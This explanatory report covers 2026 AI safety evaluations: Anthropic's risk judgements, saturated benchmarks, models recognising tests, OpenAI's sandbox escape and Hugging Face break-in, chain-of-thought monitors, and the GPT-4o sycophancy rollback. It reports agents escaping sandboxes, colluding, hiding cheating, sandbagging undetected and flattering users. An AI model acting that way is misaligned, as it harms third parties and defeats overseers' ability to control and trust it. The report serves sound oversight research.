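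METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this evidence at Anthropic's invitation. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The most reassuring answer in the staff survey was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one question was about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, and one of the five people it contacted never directly said that the model fell short.

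METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it fully replaced any researcher. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. Most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but let METR publish it without redactions.

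If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic's policy required a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as though the requirement applied. This follows the approach it took with Opus 4, and means the release no longer depends entirely on the sixteen people surveyed being right.

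In biology, Anthropic still had a demanding trial that Opus 4.6 had not passed. Experts with access to the model wrote laboratory protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought the lower figure better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6, which is above both thresholds. But a later model with an average of 3 would count as a warning only under the old threshold. A developer that changes a threshold should therefore report results against both versions so that readers can compare them, as they can with Anthropic's figures here.

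### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to applying stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. This depended on tests that could show which side of the threshold a model was on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that tests often could not show this.

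Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was too uncertain about the risk to make a strong case.

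The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds two kinds of document:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safeguards, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. Outside experts must review them in certain circumstances.

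Risk Reports are closer to a safety case than to a list of test scores. This is a sensible response to tests that no longer rule out danger, because an argument for safety can draw on safeguards and experience as well as on what a model cannot do. However, it is harder for outsiders to hold a company to an overall judgement than to a fixed threshold. The policy also became weaker because Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reasons for the overhaul included ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards for the higher levels that no company could put in place alone.

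### Later models and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's judgements about its models did not become easier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Relying on that comparison carries the same risk as clearing a medical device by comparing it with an earlier one.

In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training was tested on running influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk from manipulation. Anthropic cautioned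 that the test appeared saturated and used simulated conditions, so high scores were hard to interpret in either direction.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

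In August, OpenAI stated that it was no longer sure Astra was below the threshold, and with its September designation it began treating the model as above it. OpenAI in August and Anthropic with Opus 4 both tightened their controls while it was still uncertain whether their models had crossed the relevant threshold. If they had waited for proof, the models would have stayed under safeguards designed for weaker ones.

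### Ceilings that outside evaluators reached

Outside evaluators are also running out of difficult tests. UK AISI and METR both estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. To estimate the horizon, they need tasks that the model often fails. If the longest tasks in a collection take an expert sixteen hours and a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon might be twenty hours or two hundred.

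Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's limited set of cyber tests, even though UK AISI restricted how much text they could process on each attempt. Without that restriction, their success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate. METR reached a similar limit with general software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least sixteen hours and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks.

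These results make it harder to dismiss saturation as an excuse from developers who would rather use their own judgement. But a model that reaches the ceiling of one test may still be measurable with another. UK AISI also used simulated company networks, in which an attack takes many steps. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. On a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously beaten, Mythos Preview succeeded three times out of ten.

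Saturated tests can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. The two models looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. A developer who used those scores to argue that Mythos Preview was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5 would have been wrong.

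### Models that recognise a test

A test can provide weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, even when the tasks are still hard enough. This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that behaves well when it detects an evaluation might behave differently in real use. The same problem could affect rule-out tests, since a model that deliberately did badly would make the second step of the argument false.

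In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models not to take harmful actions covertly, and the model o3's rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased their awareness of being tested, and more when the researchers reduced it. Some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

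UK AISI later measured recognition in three Claude models, and its figures appear in Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

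Guessing would give 50% on the second measure. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests and the least likely to say so. An evaluator who only counted the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Anthropic found further signs of unspoken recognition in the model's internal activity during a test of whether it would resort to blackmail. Altering that activity directly reduced the rate of recognition, but it remained fairly high.

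UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6 in three days of testing, but warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity. Apollo Research went further and declined to give a formal assessment. It received two early versions of the model in late January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but their output often included statements that they were being evaluated. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's safety.

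Apollo's refusal kept people from treating a clean result as stronger evidence than it was. Anthropic published the refusal and released the model based on other evidence. Neither Apollo nor UK AISI announced that it was withdrawing conclusions about earlier models. Those conclusions deserved some re-examination, because Opus 4.5 could already pick out the test in 72% of pairs.

### OpenAI and the two SWE-bench tests

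OpenAI has publicly withdrawn support for two tests of programming ability and explained why each time. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a bug in real software and has to write a fix, which automatic checks then accept or reject.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented an improved version of the test. OpenAI had noticed that the original underestimated models' abilities, because some tasks were impossible and some checks rejected correct repairs. It hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks and kept 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI used the new version as one of several tests for a "Medium" risk of models acting autonomously. It already warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the software was public.

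Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some checks required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others tested for features that nobody had asked for. If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score on the full set would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

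OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Memorised answers make a model seem more capable than it is, which in a rule-out test causes at worst a false alarm. Faulty checks make it seem less capable, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it is below a dangerous level. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI published its method and detailed examples, and its own model was among those that had memorised answers.

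OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and others adopted it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would use the test to inform discussions of safety. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI then retracted its recommendation.

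The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed some of them. That is possible because some checks accept incomplete repairs, so the test can overstate ability as well as understate it.

NIST could direct users of SHA-1 to a successor with no known weakness of the same kind, but SWE-bench Pro shared a weakness with the test it replaced. Both took their tasks and checks from the history of real software projects, where programmers had written them for other purposes. OpenAI had looked for memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro before recommending it but did the full audit only afterwards. OpenAI was more cautious in its third choice, when it named no immediate successor and called for new tests written by experienced developers specifically for measuring models.

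OpenAI acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases and that it uses test results in release decisions. It did not say in either announcement whether it had re-examined any earlier decisions. The case for re-examining them is stronger here than for a test that worked on older models but not on newer ones, because the faulty checks were wrong from the start.

Anthropic had also relied on SWE-bench Verified, using its 45 hardest tasks to check whether a model could reliably do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. It set the threshold at half of them, or 22.5. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, a result Anthropic published shortly before OpenAI's audit. Anthropic corrected scores on another test on 6 March, but its list of changes up to that date includes no revision of this one. If three of the 45 tasks were impossible, Opus 4.6 would have solved more than half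 of the remaining 42. This would have had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already put in place the security that the threshold required. A developer can determine the effect of a flawed test only by tracing which decisions depended on it.

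## OpenAI's sandboxes and reasoning monitors in 2026

To find out whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try somewhere safe. OpenAI used sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach. In July 2026, some of its models escaped during a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since relied more on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

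### What OpenAI trusted its sandboxes to do

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models as agents, which can run code and use other software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents' code ran on isolated virtual computers, which controlled what the code could do and whether it could affect the outside world. For some tasks OpenAI switched off internet access, though agents could still install software through a shared internal service. In most settings it also intended agents to work without communicating with each other.

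The sandboxes mattered most in tests of hacking ability. In ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most a model could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that limit what customers' agents do. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox, the network controls around it and ordinary security alarms.

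The filters would have lowered the scores and hidden what the models could do, so there was good reason to leave them out. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify, since a monitor that doesn't intervene has little effect on a score.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that the controls balanced security and usefulness given its understanding of the threat at the time. But ExploitGym was meant to measure how good a model was at breaking software, and the sandbox was itself software, so OpenAI could not be sure the sandbox was strong enough for the test until it knew the result.

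### The Hugging Face incident

Between 8 and 13 July, agents used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, also took part.

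Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it did not know which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI realized its agents were responsible on 20 July, when it found that they had obtained the same login credentials that Hugging Face knew had been stolen. It announced its involvement the next day.

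There had been signs for weeks that the sandbox was failing.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the outage in July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
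| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and staff found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and cut off network access |

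Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI kept relying on the sandbox for nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent get past the restrictions. As OpenAI points out, some of the signs are clearer in hindsight. Suspicious activity is also easy to excuse during a hacking test.

The response to the outage in early July is harder to excuse. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, cancelled the stolen credentials and restarted the tests two days later. Agents were on the internet again the day after that. OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in one service, although the evidence cast doubt on whether the sandbox could contain these models. That conclusion was too narrow, even allowing for Gohar and colleagues' warning that people can generalise too far from a failure.

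ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way around the restrictions. OpenAI also learned how much the missing protections had contributed. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in OpenAI's products.

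### Two pauses and a demotion

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

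A second failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

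This time a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate them. The sandbox had failed again, but with far less damage because OpenAI no longer relied on it alone.

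On 18 November, OpenAI adopted a general position against relying on a sandbox alone to contain its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the July break-in as the reason. The company had been acting on this view since the summer. It has reduced its trust in sandboxes but not withdrawn it, and still relies heavily on them during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

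The main additions since July are:

- **Stronger isolation.** Sandboxes give models fewer privileges and run inside virtual machines, and separate network controls cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access.
- **Wider monitoring.** Monitors cover training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, as well as all internal deployments with tools. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models under watch.
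- **A duty to pause.** OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- **A central stop.** A system called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room itself becomes unavailable, the system refuses all requests to run a model.

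The 35 seconds start only once a person decides to intervene or a monitor triggers an intervention. If an alert takes half an hour and staff take another half hour to assess it, an agent could be active for an hour before anyone stops it. An hour would have been soon enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and the breach of Hugging Face, but it might be too slow for a more capable model.

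OpenAI now tests its sandboxes continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. In guidelines from September, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using versions of the model in training for these tests, if a safety analysis allows it. This is a clear improvement on validating a sandbox once, because the attackers in the test become more capable along with the models the sandbox must contain.

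The company also ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in its records, so this test may overstate how well they would detect new kinds of behaviour. The alert in September is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would have to find.

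In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. OpenAI was under pressure when it announced the agreement, because California had just sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

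Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which their models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Kovacs notes in SecurityWeek that all of these incidents were connected with tests by one security firm, Irregular. They may therefore have had a common cause, so they are weaker evidence about sandboxes in general than their number suggests.

### A useful but fragile technique

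A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's reasoning and looks for signs of deception, cheating or plans to get around restrictions. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues from AI companies and research institutes argued for the technique in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that today's models have to write out intermediate steps on hard tasks because the text serves as their working memory, so a model planning something harmful and complicated would probably write down part of the plan.

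Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile because ordinary decisions by developers could destroy it. If developers reward only correct answers, a model's reasoning may drift away from language that people can read. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. New designs may let models reason without writing anything. The researchers wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. They recommended monitoring as an addition to other protections.

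In March 2026 OpenAI published reassuring results about one of these dangers, that a model could disguise its reasoning if it tried. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, researchers gave 13 models problems to solve, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it all in lower case or to avoid a certain word. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but kept failing.

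Larger models did somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more training made all of them worse at it. One openly available model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control how they write their reasoning was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring. The argument seems to be that a model that cannot keep its reasoning in lower case is unlikely to be able to disguise a plan in it. But leaving out an incriminating sentence may be easier than writing every sentence in an unusual style.

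The researchers said they did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and they described the test as an early warning. OpenAI promised to report the scores for its future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its reassurance therefore applied only to existing models, and people would learn from later reports if it no longer held.

The Hugging Face incident then showed that chains of thought can reveal misconduct. Investigators found agents noting that an action was arguably unauthorised and then carrying on with it. When agents tried to hide their cheating, they described the attempt explicitly in their reasoning. OpenAI did not review the records of earlier training for such behaviour until after the incident, when it found that serious cheating and unauthorised communication had increased over the course of a run that contributed to the research model.

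### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking ability, and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. They found no sign that it hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI took this to mean that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

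OpenAI had several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. It regards alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as the main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It considered Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The worrying results about monitoring came largely from tests in which researchers had told Astra to evade it, so they measured its ability to evade monitoring rather than its inclination to do so. OpenAI also extended its monitors to all outside use of Astra with tools.

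This is a coherent argument, and OpenAI published the finding that counted against it. But the decline in monitorability may account for some of the evidence of better alignment. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better on tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its permissions. Those results are more reassuring to the extent that the tests judged Astra by its actions.

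OpenAI's finding that Astra can underperform undetected also weakens the evidence from the sandbox tests, because a failed attack is evidence of a strong sandbox only if the model was trying to succeed. OpenAI has not reported that any model held back in such a test.

### The dispute over Astra's design

Some critics were more worried about how OpenAI had built Astra. A reasoning model normally writes each step as text and reads it back before taking the next. Part of Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, which passes its output through the same layers of the network several times before writing anything. Those passes produce no text for a monitor to read. The method has strong commercial appeal. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50%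 to 90% less computing power.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if early reports of the design were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in July, and that OpenAI was counting on the same technique to prevent another incident like it.

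Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder even without such design changes, and said OpenAI was working on ways to strengthen it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He wanted an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

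OpenAI's safety overview does not say how much of the decline in monitorability came from the design, so it does not settle whether Adler and Wildeford were right about Astra itself. Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on the answer, because a method can spread after a harmless first use. If Pachocki is right that monitoring will get harder whatever design a developer chooses, avoiding looped models will not preserve it, and developers have more reason to prepare for its failure.

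Another objection applies even to a monitor that works well. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, published in July before Astra's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's use of monitoring as one layer of defence. But he was concerned that a model which gets around restrictions whenever it can has a more basic fault, and that companies were coming to treat this as normal. A monitor may catch such a model getting around a restriction, but it doesn't correct the underlying fault.

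### The proposals of November 2026

In November OpenAI suggested making progress in AI depend partly on progress in monitoring. Pachocki opened the discussion on 22 November with an essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in material it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

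log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. Pachocki wrote that powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics had appeared in models with scores below 0.8.

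Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects further new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

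OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. They also wanted rivals to accept common standards, since OpenAI had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added in a post that monitorability and alignment would be the limits on progress in the immediate term.

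These are proposals, and they lack the details needed to make them work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's plan does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity but points out that it covers only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress between them. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

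Nobody has set a level of monitorability below which developers must stop relying on chain-of-thought monitoring, and Pachocki described its successor as something still to be achieved. NIST had both an exact standard to judge SHA-1 by and a replacement ready when it retired the algorithm. The proposal is still better than waiting for an incident, because it would require developers to act when measured monitorability declines.

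Tests outside OpenAI also show the decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### More weight on a weakening technique

OpenAI's monitors are more robust than a system that only reads the chain of thought, because they first check the model's internal activity for warning patterns and also examine its actions. An agent that kept its intentions out of its reasoning could therefore still set off an alarm. But Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors under pressure, and OpenAI now relies on them more than it did before July. During training, it counts on them to detect sandbox failures, and the rapid stop is of little use unless a monitor or person notices a problem.

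Sandboxes, which restrict a model, and monitors, which watch it, are less independent than they look because both become less reliable as models improve. Models get better at finding flaws in software, which weakens sandboxes, and at controlling what they reveal, which weakens monitors. After July, OpenAI relied less on sandboxes and more on monitoring, while its own tests showed that monitoring was also becoming less reliable.

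## Two AI models taken back after release: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's sandboxes failed during the company's own tests. When a safety technique fails on a model the public is already using, someone also has to decide whether to withdraw it. OpenAI made that decision itself in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In June 2026, the US government forced the decision on Anthropic three days after the company released Claude Fable 5.

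### OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and trains it to write more answers like the ones that score well. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

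Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing users ahead of honesty. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
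| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked the new version | Positive |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers found its behaviour slightly "off" |

None of the automated release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The hands-on testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the strength of good test results despite a few people's unease, chiefly because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

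OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well in both the training and the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they deserved extra weight because they came from a different source.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty update for three or four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short exposure affected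 many people.

In that first explanation, OpenAI said little more than that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the much longer account of 2 May, which details the failed checks, and compared it to a good engineering report after an outage.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates:

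- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was indirect and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI withdrew the update and promised that A/B test results would no longer outweigh testers' doubts. Outsiders cannot easily check this promise, because OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a release. It also did not say whether it had re-examined earlier GPT-4o updates, which it had released without a test for sycophancy.

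### From the release of Fable 5 to its return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the general public from using those abilities.

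The most important safeguards were filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. The company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous. This "safety margin" was wider than on any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored use, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Before release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

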